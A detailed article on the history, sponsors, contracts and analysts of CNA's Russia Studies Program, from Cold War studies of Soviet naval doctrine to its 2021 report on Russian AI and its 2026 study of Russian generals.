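# The CNA Russia Studies Program: history, sponsors, analysts and research on Russian AI

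## CNA and its studies of the Soviet and Russian navies before the present program

The Russia Studies Program is a team of military analysts at CNA, a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia. The team studies the Russian armed forces for US officials, largely from Russian-language sources, and in recent years it has also covered Russian artificial intelligence (AI) and military robots. According to CNA's *Russia Studies Program* page, the organization's Russian-language work goes back to studies of Soviet naval doctrine in the 1960s. Before the present program, CNA had a Cold War group that read Soviet naval journals and, after the Soviet Union collapsed, held a series of seminars with Russian scholars and officers.

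### From a wartime research group to CNA

CNA grew out of the Second World War. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs 2017), a short history by CNA's staff writer, begins in early 1942, when German submarines were sinking freighters within sight of the American coast. The Navy asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to assemble a team of civilian scientists. Within about a month he had seven, who became the Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. One of their early studies was of depth charges, which American aircraft set to explode as deep as 75 feet. The group calculated that by the time a submarine had dived that far, nobody could guess which way it had turned. They advised a setting of 25 feet and a ban on attacking submarines that had been under for more than 30 seconds, and the kill rate rose fivefold. The group called this work operations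 research. Analysts formed a theory of how a military operation worked, then tested it against data they often collected themselves at the bases.

After the war, the group continued as the Operations Evaluation Group under a contract that MIT held with the Navy. In 1962 the Navy merged it with several newer research bodies to form the Center for Naval Analyses, where political scientists worked alongside the physicists and mathematicians for the first time. One of the newer bodies, the Institute for Naval Studies, worked on long-range strategy, and the analysts who later read Soviet journals worked there.

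The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). FFRDCs are privately run, meet a long-term research need of a government sponsor, and may not compete for work as ordinary contractors do. CNA's sponsor is the Department of the Navy. Until 1990 a university or outside institute always managed the contract, the last being the Hudson Institute. This arrangement was meant to protect the analysts' independence, but by the 1980s the changes of manager were causing instability. In October 1990 CNA became an independent nonprofit with its own board of trustees.

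Independence also let CNA work directly for civilian agencies. Earlier, even a study for the Department of Labor had to go through the Navy. The new corporation could keep the Center for Naval Analyses as its FFRDC and take other work separately, and in 1993 its managers decided to set up the Institute for Public Research to do that other work. By 2017 about a quarter of CNA's analysts worked at the institute, on subjects such as policing, education and air traffic. Before 1990, "CNA" and "the Center for Naval Analyses" were two names for the same organization, and histories of its Cold War work use them interchangeably.

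### Two ways of studying the Soviet navy

Until 1970 the operations analysts mostly studied American forces. That year the Navy's intelligence chief asked them to apply the same methods to the Soviet fleet. Boroughs recounts that by the end of the year CNA had a "Red-side" section of eight civilian scientists and eight naval officers. Within two years it produced a manual of Soviet naval tactics, known as "Red ATP-1", which the Navy distributed throughout the fleet. "Red Cells" then became a regular part of CNA's work on exercises. One half of a cell estimated what Soviet satellites and radio interception could have picked up from an American battle group. It passed only that information to the other half, which had to work out where the ships were and what they were doing.

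This study of tactics relied on observing ships. A different group studied what the Soviet navy was for and how Moscow would use it in a major war. James McConnell, who specialized in the Soviet military press, came to CNA in 1963 after eleven years at the National Security Agency. Robert Weinland arrived in 1966. Bradford Dismukes, a former Navy intelligence officer, followed in 1969 and managed the group. They used open-source analysis, which Dismukes (2018), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, defines as reading what an adversary says in public and inferring its real beliefs and intentions.

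Dismukes argues that Soviet censorship helped analysts learn about the secretive state's war plans from a magazine. Because censors vetted every publication, everyone wrote much the same things in much the same words. A small change in a standard formula could therefore be significant, and a sudden reversal almost certainly was. McConnell added that Soviet writers tended to imply a point instead of stating it, often by writing about history when they meant the present.

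### The bastion case

The group's best-known work was on Soviet submarines. In the 1960s the Office of Naval Intelligence and the Navy's planners expected a third Battle of the Atlantic, in which Soviet submarines would attack the convoys carrying American troops and supplies to Europe. German submarines had come close to cutting Britain's supply lines in both world wars, and by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had built more than 500 attack submarines.

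Doubts about the official view of Soviet naval strategy appeared before CNA had a settled alternative. Hattendorf (2003), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Navy's Maritime Strategy, 1977–1986*, traces them through the documents. In 1968 Robert Herrick, a naval intelligence officer, published a book arguing that Soviet naval strategy was basically defensive. The publisher found this so far from the official view that it added a preface saying so. The same year, Weinland noted that in any Atlantic campaign, American forces hunting submarines to protect shipping might also sink Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, by accident or otherwise, and that Moscow would have to worry about this.

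According to Dismukes, CNA was telling the Navy by 1970 that attacks on Atlantic shipping had a low priority in Soviet plans. By 1973 it thought instead that the main wartime job of the Soviet surface fleet, aircraft and attack submarines was probably to protect the missile submarines, which would stay in "bastions", defended waters near the Soviet coast. In a mid-1973 paper that Hattendorf quotes, Dismukes wrote more cautiously, asking the Navy "at the least" to include such scenarios in its planning.

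The richest evidence came from the Soviet naval journal *Morskoi sbornik*, which was available by subscription. Between February 1972 and February 1973 it ran eleven articles, totaling more than 54,000 words, under the name of Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the navy's commander in chief. McConnell concluded from them that the Soviet Union intended to hold back at least some of its submarine missiles through the main fighting, even in a nuclear war, to bargain with them and influence the peace terms.

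In *Sea power rivalry*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Huckabey (2018) traces McConnell's reasoning. In 1966 the Soviet defense minister had given missile submarines two jobs, to deter an aggressor in peacetime and to defeat it in war. After the party congress of 1971, the next minister mentioned deterrence but left out "decisively defeating" the enemy. A new submarine missile, which flew 4,200 nautical miles in tests in late 1972, made it possible to hit much of the United States from northern waters. Missiles on the older Yankee-class submarines had a range of only 1,600 nautical miles, so those boats had to get past Western defenses into the open ocean. In his articles, Gorshkov wrote surprisingly little about winning a war at sea, but a great deal about how navies shape the settlement afterwards.

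The Russian words *zashchita* and *oborona* both translate into English as "defense". According to Dismukes, *zashchita* tasks came from the General Staff and meant fighting and winning the war, which was the job of the land-based missiles. *Oborona* tasks came from the Defense Council, the highest political body in the field, and meant securing the war's political aims, which was the job of the navy's missiles. A reader of translations would have missed this difference, which Dismukes calls decisive for McConnell's interpretation. The group still did much of its work from translations, which Dismukes considered a good second-best, because analysts who spoke Russian were rare.

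McConnell also drew on Gorshkov's view of the British admiral John Jellicoe, who kept the Grand Fleet in protected anchorages at Scapa Flow for most of the First World War and, Jutland aside, did not commit it to battle. Soviet naval historians had condemned this for forty years, but Gorshkov praised it. McConnell took his praise for keeping a fleet in reserve as a description of Soviet plans. Hattendorf's summary of McConnell's study also reports the reversal, so the account does not depend on Dismukes's memory alone.

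The Navy's planners were not persuaded. They thought no competent navy would tie down its main forces guarding submarines, and no government would print its war plans in a monthly publication. Dismukes remembers the reaction as "What are those people smoking over there?" In 1980 a secret intelligence source confirmed the interpretation, and the Navy built its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s partly around threatening the bastions. CNA's analysts did not see the new evidence, because the Navy restricted it to a small circle of intelligence analysts and senior officers and treated CNA, its own research center, as a contractor.

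### How well the story holds up

Dismukes told this story at a seminar for CNA's 75th anniversary in November 2017, more than thirty years after the events. He presented it as a Greek tragedy and described the planners' lines as a composite with "a dash of poetic license". Boroughs wrote for the same anniversary and thanks Dismukes for help, so the two CNA accounts are not independent. Hattendorf and Huckabey are better checks on his account. Hattendorf, a historian at the Naval War College, worked from interviews and office files in 1986–1989, and his study stayed secret until 1998. Huckabey interviewed Dismukes and Weinland but also used declassified intelligence reports.

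Both historians support the central claim. CNA analysts proposed in 1973 that the Soviet navy would protect its missile submarines, and by 1974 that it would withhold their missiles. Both proposals came years before the secret evidence, and Hattendorf states that later evidence supported McConnell. But both historians' accounts differ from this story in several places.

CNA's analysts disagreed about what the Gorshkov articles meant, and its 1974 report on them contained three interpretations. Weinland thought Gorshkov was trying to limit the damage from arms talks and a policy review. Michael MccGwire, a former British intelligence officer, thought he was pleading for the navy in an internal argument. McConnell thought he was announcing settled doctrine, but wrote that "considerable reserve is still warranted". In 1975 these three and Herrick published their views together and admitted that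 no evidence had yet settled the matter. The credit Dismukes gives "CNA" for being right therefore belongs mainly to McConnell's line of argument, although MccGwire essentially agreed with him about the withheld missiles.

The Navy also paid more attention to CNA's work than the tragic account suggests. The Director of Naval Intelligence, Rear Admiral Earl Rectanus, praised CNA's analysis of the articles and asked for more, and CNA drafted material for the Navy's contribution to a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. A planning office on the Navy staff endorsed CNA's conclusion about the submarines but warned that little was known. An estimate completed in January 1974, which Huckabey cites, already mentioned that the Soviets might create "sanctuary areas" for their submarines, but did not develop the idea much.

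Hattendorf records a more damaging episode that Dismukes leaves out. In 1977 CNA sent a book chapter by McConnell to the Office of Naval Intelligence for clearance. Analysts there checked the references and found a body of Soviet writing that naval intelligence had hardly used. They also concluded that McConnell had misquoted the texts, exaggerated, and read more into them than they supported. The passage on withholding did not appear in the published book. McConnell was right about Soviet strategy, but that does not show that the quotations were accurate. The episode makes the Navy's resistance look less like simple prejudice against open sources.

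McConnell may have been right in 1974 about where Soviet strategy was heading, but not about the strategy then in force. CNA was reading Soviet military theory, which might not become policy, while naval intelligence was watching fleet exercises, which showed the strategy already in force. Captain William Manthorpe, one of the officers who reviewed the chapter, said that "if you want to be early you may be wrong", while those who wait to be sure will be late. Hattendorf judges that neither side had solid evidence in the late 1970s. Intelligence from the winter of 1980–81 showed that the fleet was in the early stages of adopting the bastion concept. If that is correct, Dismukes goes too far in saying that the Navy had spent at least six years preparing for the wrong enemy, because for part of that time the Soviet fleet may still have been moving toward the strategy that McConnell described.

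Even the secret evidence did not convince everyone at first. When intelligence officers briefed it in August 1981, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, did not believe that the Soviets would operate their fleet that way. His disbelief somewhat weakens Dismukes's explanation that CNA failed because open sources had no standing, since the conclusion was hard to accept whatever the source. CNA was also less completely excluded than Dismukes implies. He and McConnell continued to study Soviet responses to an American campaign against the bastions, though without the restricted material, and the Navy staff and naval intelligence commissioned some of that work.

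CNA's publications give different dates for the start of the tradition. The program's page dates it to the 1960s, while Boroughs puts the "dramatic birth" of open-source analysis at CNA in the 1970s. Both dates are defensible, but the later one fits the surviving account of the work better. McConnell was reading the Soviet military press at CNA from 1963, and Weinland's paper on submarines dates from 1968, but the work that made the method a recognized specialty began with the Gorshkov articles.

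### Seminars with the Russians

After the Cold War, CNA's analysts could meet the people whose journals they had been reading. According to *CNA's Russia Program, 1991-2004* (Gaffney and Gorenburg 2005), the program began with a conference in September 1990, to which CNA invited four Russians, and a trip to Moscow, Kiev and St. Petersburg in the autumn of 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. CNA's president, Robert Murray, led the small team that made the trip. Sixteen seminars followed between September 1992 and December 2002. CNA's partner was a civilian body, the Institute for USA and Canada Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences, but serving and retired admirals from both navies took part. The U.S. Navy paid for the program to promote cooperation between the two fleets.

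The visits gave the Americans a new kind of evidence about the force Gorshkov had built. CNA staff toured bases of the Northern, Baltic and Pacific fleets and found that the piers had almost no utilities, so ships wore out from generating their own power in port. They heard that it took three ships to get one to sea. The old dispute over submarines also returned in a new form. Russian participants kept asking for zones near their coast that would be closed to American anti-submarine forces, and the Americans kept answering that the high seas were open to all. At Vladivostok in February 1997, two submariners, Rear Admirals Nikolay Konorev and Malcolm Fages, compared how their navies prepared captains for an order to launch.

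Gaffney and Gorenburg credit the program with a role in the creation of the Nunn-Lugar program. In December 1991 CNA hosted a meeting at which two visiting Russian scholars told Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin of their fears about unsecured nuclear weapons. Nunn then cut a stalled billion-dollar aid proposal to $500 million for nuclear security alone, and Congress soon passed it as Nunn-Lugar. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the account comes from the organizers, and Nunn was already working on aid to Russia.

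As the Russian navy ran out of fuel and money, there was less and less to cooperate on, and by 2000 naval matters were no longer on the agenda. *Sustaining US-Russian Strategic Relations*, by Gaffney, Gorenburg and colleagues, reports on the sixteenth seminar, the last full one. A smaller meeting followed in October 2003. After a trip to Moscow that November, Gaffney and Gorenburg wrote *The Future of Russia and the Russian Navy* (2004), much of which covers Russian politics, the economy and the defense budget. The US Navy, by then occupied with the Middle East and terrorism, lost interest and cancelled the program.

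A few people worked in more than one period of CNA's research on Russia, but nobody is known to have worked on the Soviet-navy studies, the post-Soviet seminars and the present program. Dismukes's list of the Soviet-navy analysts includes Ken Kennedy and Lauren Van Metre (spelled "Van Meter" there), whose names also appear among the CNA staff of the post-Soviet seminars. Dmitry Gorenburg helped write up the later seminars and has publications listed for 2019 on an archived version of CNA's *Russia Studies Program* page. Gaffney and Gorenburg wrote in 2005 that the seminar program had ended, and mentioned only some separate CNA work on the Black Sea that did not involve the Russians. The evidence supports a continuing interest in Russia at CNA, but it does not show that a single team has worked without a break since the 1960s.

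## Where the program sits in CNA and who pays for it

CNA's public pages give no founding date for the Russia Studies Program under its present name. The name probably first appears in GovExec's *Samuel Bendett*, an undated biography of one of the program's analysts. The latest article linked there is from 12 December 2017. The biography calls Bendett an associate research analyst, while CNA's *Samuel Bendett* page, with entries up to January 2020, calls him a research analyst, so the biography probably dates from 2018 or 2019. The earliest use with a firm date is from 4 June 2020, when the host of an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced Bendett as a member of the "Russian Studies Program" (transcript in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*, 2020).

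The team may have existed before it was called the Russia Studies Program. In June 2017 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, began paying CNA to rebuild American expertise on the Russian military. The foundation's description of the grant, on its *CNA Corporation* page, mentions CNA but no Russia program. The program's name appeared soon afterwards, but there is no evidence that the grant created the program.

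### Moves within CNA

Bendett's early biographies put the program in CNA's International Affairs Group. By June 2020 it was in the Adversary Analysis Group. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), the team's long report on Russian AI, credits the work to the "CNA Russia Studies Program", but Ken Gause, director of the Adversary Analytics Program, approved it in May 2021. Three months later Michael Kofman approved another of the team's reports as research program director of the Russia Studies Program. Both programs belonged to the same division, Strategy, Policy, Plans, and Programs.

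The Russia team most likely worked under Gause until mid-2021 and then became a research program of equal rank. The signatures are weak evidence for this, because the approver could vary for other reasons. In October 2021 the head of the division, Eric Thompson, approved a report with Kofman as lead author. "Adversary Analysis Group" and "Adversary Analytics Program" look like two names for one unit, though CNA does not confirm this.

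The team's position within CNA later became less clear. *Samuel Bendett* (2024), a biography for a December 2024 meeting of the National Defense Industrial Association, describes Bendett as a member of the "Russian military analysis team" and places him in a Countering Threats and Challenges Program. Either CNA had moved the team into a larger program, or the biography used the names loosely. Carnegie Corporation used the older name for a grant in September 2023, and CNA used it again in December 2025.

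By June 2026 CNA's website listed the program under a Regional, Strategy, and Policy Analysis Division. In mid-2025 CNA's *Analyses* page still listed Strategy, Policy, Plans, and Programs separately from China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs. CNA seems to have merged these two divisions, or most of them, between mid-2025 and June 2026, because it now describes both the Russia program and its work on China since 1998 as part of the new division. The program kept its name and its description of its work.

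### What the program delivers

The program's customers can order classified or unclassified studies, workshops and wargames. In a one-page summary dated 3 December 2025, CNA (2025) lists the subjects as what Russia's armed forces can do, how they fight, the country's foreign policy and "complex strategic issues", and the regions as the United States, Europe, Central Asia and the Indo-Pacific. An archived program page from about January 2021 listed eight specialties: the Russian navy, decision-making, escalation and deterrence, combat operations, military reform, information and cyber operations, nuclear strategy, and unmanned systems and AI. The 2025 summary mentions neither AI nor today's Russian navy, but it is too short for the omission to show that CNA had dropped them.

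The public reports are often narrower than either description suggests. CNA'sage for the program lists studies of Russia's railway troops, military logistics, mobilization, arms exports and combat aircraft, many of them prompted by the war in Ukraine. In 2019 CNA also published several papers on the Russian military by outside experts, including one by the Russian military journalist Aleksei Ramm on the modernization of the army and one by Igor Delanoe, of a French-Russian research center in Moscow, on the Black Sea Fleet. In 2025 Dmitry Gorenburg and other CNA staff produced a comic card game, *Cards Against NATO*, in which Russia makes trouble for NATO and NATO tries to limit it.

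CNA produces about 500 analyses a year and posts only those it can release. It does not publish a figure for the Russia program, so nobody can calculate from public records how much of the program's work is classified.

### Reading a title page

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Defense Department's AI office, requested CNA's May 2021 report on Russian AI, as Edmonds and colleagues state in their executive summary. The Office of Naval Research awarded the contract, number N00014-16-D-5003. The first six characters identify that office, and "16" is the year. The contract numbers in CNA's reports for the Defense Department can therefore be misread as showing who requested the work.

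*Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021), which Kofman approved in August 2021, has the same contract number. It studies how Russia plans to fight a regional or large-scale war. The standard government form after the title page lists the sponsoring agency as United States European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe. The two reports therefore had different sponsors under one contract number, and neither sponsor was a Navy office.

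That is because the contract is an indefinite-delivery one, as the "D" in its number shows. Under such a contract, the government agrees general terms first and orders particular pieces of work later. According to the official announcement, reproduced on HigherGov's *N0001416D5003* page, the Office of Naval Research awarded this one in March 2016, without competing bids, to keep the entire Center for Naval Analyses running. The award committed no money. Funds came with individual task orders, from accounts including the Navy's, the Marine Corps's and defense-wide ones.

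A new general contract, N00014-22-D-7001, replaced it in December 2021. Its first task order used $2.18 million of Air Force money, according to HigherGov's *N0001422D7001* page. The ordering period runs to 31 December 2026, and the original announcement included options to extend it to the end of 2031.

The 2021 reports carry "Distribution Statement A", which means anyone may have a copy. Other letters limit a document to government agencies or their contractors. Those limits can apply even to unclassified work, so a report missing from public view is not necessarily secret. The statement covers who may read a document and does not imply official endorsement of its contents.

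The disclaimer describes the report as "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue" and adds that the sponsor may not share it. The findings are therefore CNA's, and it would be wrong to quote the AI report as the Pentagon's view of Russia. But all three of the 2021 reports have the same wording, so it doesn't show how much a particular sponsor commented on a draft.

### The sponsors

European Command appears most often as a sponsor in the public reports. It also paid for *Russian Approaches to Competition* (Kofman, Gorenburg and colleagues, 2021), the October report that Thompson approved. Both European Command reports list the same task number on their forms, D472.00, which suggests that they came from one larger order.

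CNA has continued to work for European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative. Its research highlights for October 2025 describe a study of Russia's relations with India that Gorenburg and colleagues carried out at the initiative's request (CNA, 2025). They tracked political, military and economic indicators and found relations steady overall, with trade up since the invasion of Ukraine and arms sales down. An earlier notice on APAN, a Defense Department information-sharing site, announced that the initiative and JAIC would jointly host a discussion of the AI report with two of its authors.

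CNA's public summaries often omit sponsors. The October 2025 highlights cover five reports on Russia, but CNA names the office that requested the report only for the one on India. Some of the other four may have used foundation money, but CNA does not say which.

The foundation in question is Carnegie Corporation. On its page *CNA's The Russian Way of War*, CNA credits "a grant" from the foundation for its public reports on Russian military affairs. The foundation's own list shows six grants to CNA, five on the Russian military and one on arms control:

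| Awarded | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 24 months | New research and a community of experts on the Russian military |
| March 2018 | 40 months | Risks and options if US-Russian nuclear arms control ends |
| June 2019 | 24 months | Expanding the field of Russian military studies |
| June 2021 | 27 months | Expanding the field of Russian military studies |
| September 2023 | 24 months | Russia's war on Ukraine |
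| September 2025 | 24 months | How Russia is rebuilding its military |

The five military grants follow one another almost without a gap, and the latest runs until September 2027. Carnegie Corporation made the first because it believed American understanding of the Russian military had declined after the Cold War. It wanted CNA to publish, hold meetings and, as far as politics allowed, build contacts with Russian military analysts. Grant descriptions from 2021 onward don't mention such contacts. The 2025 grant funds research on manpower, weapons production, the command structure and the new military elite.

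The program's budget is not public. The foundation's list gives no amounts. HigherGov puts spending under the 2016 contract at about $560 million over nearly six years, and the successor contract has a ceiling of $1.217 billion, but both figures also cover work on fleet tactics, logistics, personnel and many other subjects. The US Navy's *Center For Naval Analyses* budget request for 2020 included $41.2 million for the center and $6.4 million for its Marine Corps work. Together these amounts are roughly half the average yearly spending under the 2016 contract, so the center depended heavily on other accounts, some of which were also the Navy's.

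### Independence from the sponsors

The office that pays for a study chooses its subject, and over time these choices shape what the program knows about. If European Command orders work on Russian strategy and nobody orders work on mistakes in American policy toward Russia, the program will produce a lot about Russian strategy and little about those mistakes, however honest its analysts are. CNA's 2025 summary begins with the challenges that Russia poses to the United States, which is natural for a military customer but isn't a neutral starting point.

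CNA's case for its independence rests largely on its status as a federally funded center. In its budget request, the Navy describes the center's analyses as "independent, objective, and expert". The general contract gives this some support, since the Navy awarded it without competition and pays CNA's costs plus a fixed fee, so CNA earns the same fee whether or not the Navy likes its conclusions. These terms protect the program less than the center as a whole. The center has a long contract, but a team within it still needs individual offices to place orders, and an office that disliked one study could decline to pay for the next.

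The published findings are mildly reassuring that the analysts do not simply exaggerate threats to please their sponsors. JAIC, which promoted military AI, might have welcomed an alarming report about a rival, but Edmonds and colleagues told it that Russia lagged behind the larger players in the field. The October 2021 report for European Command described Russian strategy as offensive but called the evidence for a central role of ideology thin. However, the government cleared these findings for release, and any that it held back could be different.

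Sponsors' questions can also be broad enough to leave the answer open. According to Air University's *Russian Way of War Doctrine and Military Thought* page, one topic that the Russia Strategic Initiative suggested to military researchers is simply to analyze the Russian way of war, which implies no preferred answer. If the initiative's requests to CNA are similar, it influences what the analysts study more than what they conclude.

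The Carnegie grants widen the choice of subjects and pay for work that the public can read. But the foundation also has its own aims. Its 2018 grant was for finding ways to keep US-Russian relations stable without binding arms limits, a goal that assumes stability is worth preserving. Having two kinds of sponsor makes the program less dependent on either, though how much less is unclear without knowing what each contributes.

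Kofman approved the August 2021 report and was also its lead author, so the approval line is not evidence of an independent check. Other people at CNA may well have reviewed the draft.

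## The analysts and changes in the staff

CNA says the program's current staff includes native Russian speakers, people trained in history or the social sciences, and people who know military operations well.

The evidence on individual analysts comes mainly from biographies and bylines. Biographies give a person's title but rarely the date when a job began or ended, and many are undated. Bylines are dated but often omit the employer. Job changes can therefore often be dated only to within a year or two.

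### Michael Kofman and the post of director

Michael Kofman is the only person known to have held the title of director of the Russia Studies Program. He studied political science at Northeastern University and international security at Georgetown, and worked at the National Defense University, the Pentagon's university in Washington. At CNA he studied how the Russian military thinks about war and plans to fight. He was lead author of the August and October 2021 reports for European Command, and his shorter articles from 2019 and 2020 cover the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, Russian demographics and defense cooperation with China.

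He probably became director between February and August 2021. On 23 February, CNAS (2021) announced that he was joining it as an adjunct senior fellow and called him a senior research scientist in CNA's program. By August he was approving reports as research program director. These dates fit with the team apparently becoming its own research program in the middle of that year. But a director might also hold the grade of senior research scientist, so he may already have been director in February.

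Kofman left in 2023 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he is a senior fellow in the Russia and Eurasia Program, according to the endowment's *Michael Kofman* page. The endowment is separate from Carnegie Corporation, which funds CNA's public work on Russia, although Andrew Carnegie founded both. Lawfare's undated *Michael Kofman* page still lists him as CNA's director.

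No public record names a later director of the program. In June 2026 CNA listed Dmitry Gorenburg, a senior research scientist, as the program's contact, but that is not evidence that he runs it. He had the same title that August.

According to CNA's *David Knoll, Ph.D* page, Knoll directs the Countering Threats and Challenges Program and in that role oversees the Russia Studies Program, along with work on security cooperation and the design of military forces. The page confirms that CNA had moved the Russia team under that larger program, as Samuel Bendett's biography of December 2024 indicated. It is undated but mentions the "Department of War", a name that the Trump administration introduced for the Defense Department in September 2025, so the arrangement is fairly recent. Knoll specializes in irregular warfare and military innovation more than Russia, but at the Pentagon in 2022–2023 he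 directed a study of what American forces could learn from the war in Ukraine.

Knoll's title is research program director, the same title Kofman used in August 2021. CNA may therefore have dropped the separate post of Russia director when it moved the team, most likely between Kofman's departure and the end of 2024. Another person may lead the team day to day under a title that CNA does not publish.

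### Gorenburg, Edmonds and Bendett

Dmitry Gorenburg joined CNA in 2000 and helped write up the last seminars with Russian scholars and officers. He is the clearest link between those seminars and the present program. He is a native Russian speaker and has a Harvard doctorate in political science. He first studied ethnic politics, and his 2003 book, *Nationalism for the Masses*, is about minorities in Russia. CNA's *Dmitry Gorenburg, Ph.D* page lists his recent subjects as Russian naval strategy, decision-making by the country's senior leaders, relations with China, and influence operations.

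In March 2025 CNA's trustees gave Dmitry Gorenburg their award for 2024. Linda Petrone, the trustee who presented it, praised him for keeping the focus on Russia "while so many shifted away from it", and CNA credited his work with drawing other Russia specialists to the organization. His bylines support part of this praise. His author page on War on the Rocks, a national security commentary website, lists articles from November 2014 onward, including one from February 2015 on why the Russian navy was not about to collapse. He was therefore publishing on the Russian military well before Carnegie Corporation's first grant in 2017. He and Kofman wrote together on Syria in March 2016, though the byline does not show whether Kofman was at CNA by then.

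There is less information about the years between the end of the seminars and 2014. The Wilson Center's page *Dmitry Gorenburg* lists a second title for him, director of Russian and East European programs at CNA. The page is probably old, because it places CNA in Alexandria rather than Arlington. The title suggests that CNA had some organized work on Russia under Gorenburg before the present program, but his post was different from the one Kofman held.

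Jeffrey Edmonds came to CNA from government. He graduated from West Point, served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and analyzed foreign militaries for the Central Intelligence Agency. He then became director for Russia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, and was acting senior director during the 2017 presidential transition. According to his Wilson Center biography, he also led a review of Russia policy that produced a strategy the president approved. At CNA he wrote about Russian foreign policy, NATO and space, and was lead author of the 2021 report on Russian AI.

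Edmonds later returned to government as senior adviser to the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, with a portfolio that included the war in Ukraine. CNAS's *Jeffrey Edmonds* page lists this as his most recent government post and senior analyst at CNA as his current job. Neither biography is dated, but the first lists 22 years in the Army and its reserves and the second lists 28, so they were written about six years apart. He was probably back at CNA by August 2025, when he wrote an article about Russia's relations with India with Gorenburg and Julian Waller, another CNA analyst. Gorenburg led a CNA study of the same subject that year. The CNAS page mentions only CNA, so it does not confirm that Edmonds has rejoined the Russia program.

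Samuel Bendett is the program's specialist in drones, military robots and AI. He studied at Brandeis University and Tufts University's Fletcher School, then worked for the US Congress, private companies and nonprofits. At the National Defense University he researched how governments could use new technologies in a crisis. CNA's *Samuel Bendett* page says he did this research for two offices of the secretary of defense, one for policy and one for buying weapons. The page also lists the Russian navy and Moscow's influence in other former Soviet states among his subjects, so his early work at CNA was broader than the robotics he is now known for.

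CNA (2025) called Bendett an advisor with the Russia Studies Program in its notes to a 9 April 2025 podcast on uncrewed systems in Ukraine. His previous title was research analyst. CNA does not explain the new title, which could mean a promotion or a looser, part-time arrangement.

### Anya Fink and Kasey Stricklin

Anya Fink has left CNA for the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan research to members and committees of Congress. Her byline on the service's report *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* lists her as an analyst in US defense policy in both the version dated 22 May 2025 and the one dated 22 April 2026. This is her latest confirmed position.

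Before joining CNA, Anya Loukianova Fink worked on nuclear security at the Stanley Foundation, spent a year at the RAND Corporation studying Russian military writing on how conflicts escalate, and held a fellowship in the US Senate, according to the European Leadership Network's *Dr Anya Loukianova Fink* page. The University of Maryland's *Experts in Residence* notice lists her in the Russia Studies Program and gives 2016 as the year of her doctorate. Her publications in 2020 and early 2021 include a chapter on how Russia assesses the strategic balance and an article on the obstacles to wider arms control between the United States and Russia. She was also the second author of the August 2021 report on Russian military strategy.

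The date of her move is less certain, but it must fall between that report and May 2025. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland lists her research post there, which she held alongside her CNA job, as 2009–2023. If she left both jobs at once, she left CNA in 2023, the same year as Kofman, but there is no direct evidence that she left them together. Her work in Congress still draws on the program's. The 2026 paper links to two CNA reports on Russian military planning, including the August 2021 study she wrote with Kofman and others.

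Much less is known about Kasey Stricklin. Lawfare's undated *Kasey Stricklin* page lists her at CNA, specializing in disinformation, propaganda and the technology used to spread them. In 2020 she published articles on Russia's coronavirus messaging, its reasons for using disinformation and changes in its election disinformation. Her work on the navy includes an August 2019 guide, written with Gorenburg, to how Russian officers become admirals. Her latest dated entry on the archived program page is from October 2020. CNA's recent pages on the program do not mention her, but they name very few people. She may well have left, but no public record confirms it or gives a new employer.

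### The team in 2026

The program page CNA archived in about January 2021 lists publications by ten people, not counting outside co-authors. Later records place four of them at CNA: Gorenburg, Waller, Bendett and Edmonds. Kofman and Fink have jobs elsewhere. The present positions of the other four, Stricklin, Mary Chesnut, Paul Schwartz and Paul Saunders, are unclear. Chesnut published on women in the Russian military in September 2020. Schwartz wrote a long chapter on Russian science and technology for the US Army War College in 2019. In June 2023 he published with Gorenburg on military cooperation between Russia and China, but it is unclear from the byline whether he was still at CNA. Saunders wrote mainly about US-Russian relations.

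*Russia's Next Top General* (Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues, 25 August 2026) is the best recent source on who works together. The article's biographies place three of its four authors in the Russia Studies Program. Waller, a research scientist there, studies how authoritarian governments work and how their elites make decisions, and also teaches at George Washington University. In 2020 he was writing about the parliament of Belarus. Gabriela Rosa-Hernandez, who is not on the archived page, works on Russian strategic deterrence, military thought and battlefield medicine. The fourth author, Cornell Overfield, is a CNA maritime law analyst from outside the program.

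The article summarizes a CNA report on how Russian officers reach the top. The four authors built datasets of promotions and removals entirely from public Russian-language sources and examined the careers of 125 senior commanders. Officers who became major generals before the age of 46 were more likely to rise to three or four stars. Commanders of military districts, the regional headquarters that train and supply the armies, stayed in the post for an average of 2.9 years before the 2022 invasion and one year since. No one in the General Staff's leadership has been removed since 2018.

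Gorenburg and colleagues also try to predict who will succeed Valery Gerasimov, the 70-year-old chief of the General Staff. Based on past patterns, they consider Aleksandr Chaiko the strongest candidate because his career closely resembles Gerasimov's, but they think the younger Andrey Mordvichev may be the most likely choice. Only four people have held the post since 2000, and they acknowledge that most of the senior positions they studied have had too few holders for statistical analysis.

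The study builds on CNA's earlier work on naval leaders, including Gorenburg and Stricklin's guide from seven years before. This research has continued with mostly different people, and Gorenburg is the main link to the earlier work. The program has lost its only known director and its main writer on arms control, but it has kept several experienced analysts and added at least one new one.

CNA also has Russia specialists whose connection to the program is unclear. CNA's *Michael B. Petersen, Ph.D* page describes him as a principal research scientist who previously directed the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the Naval War College and advised the head of the Navy. The page does not list him as a member of the Russia Studies Program, so his work should not be credited to it without other evidence.

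### Outside posts and public comments

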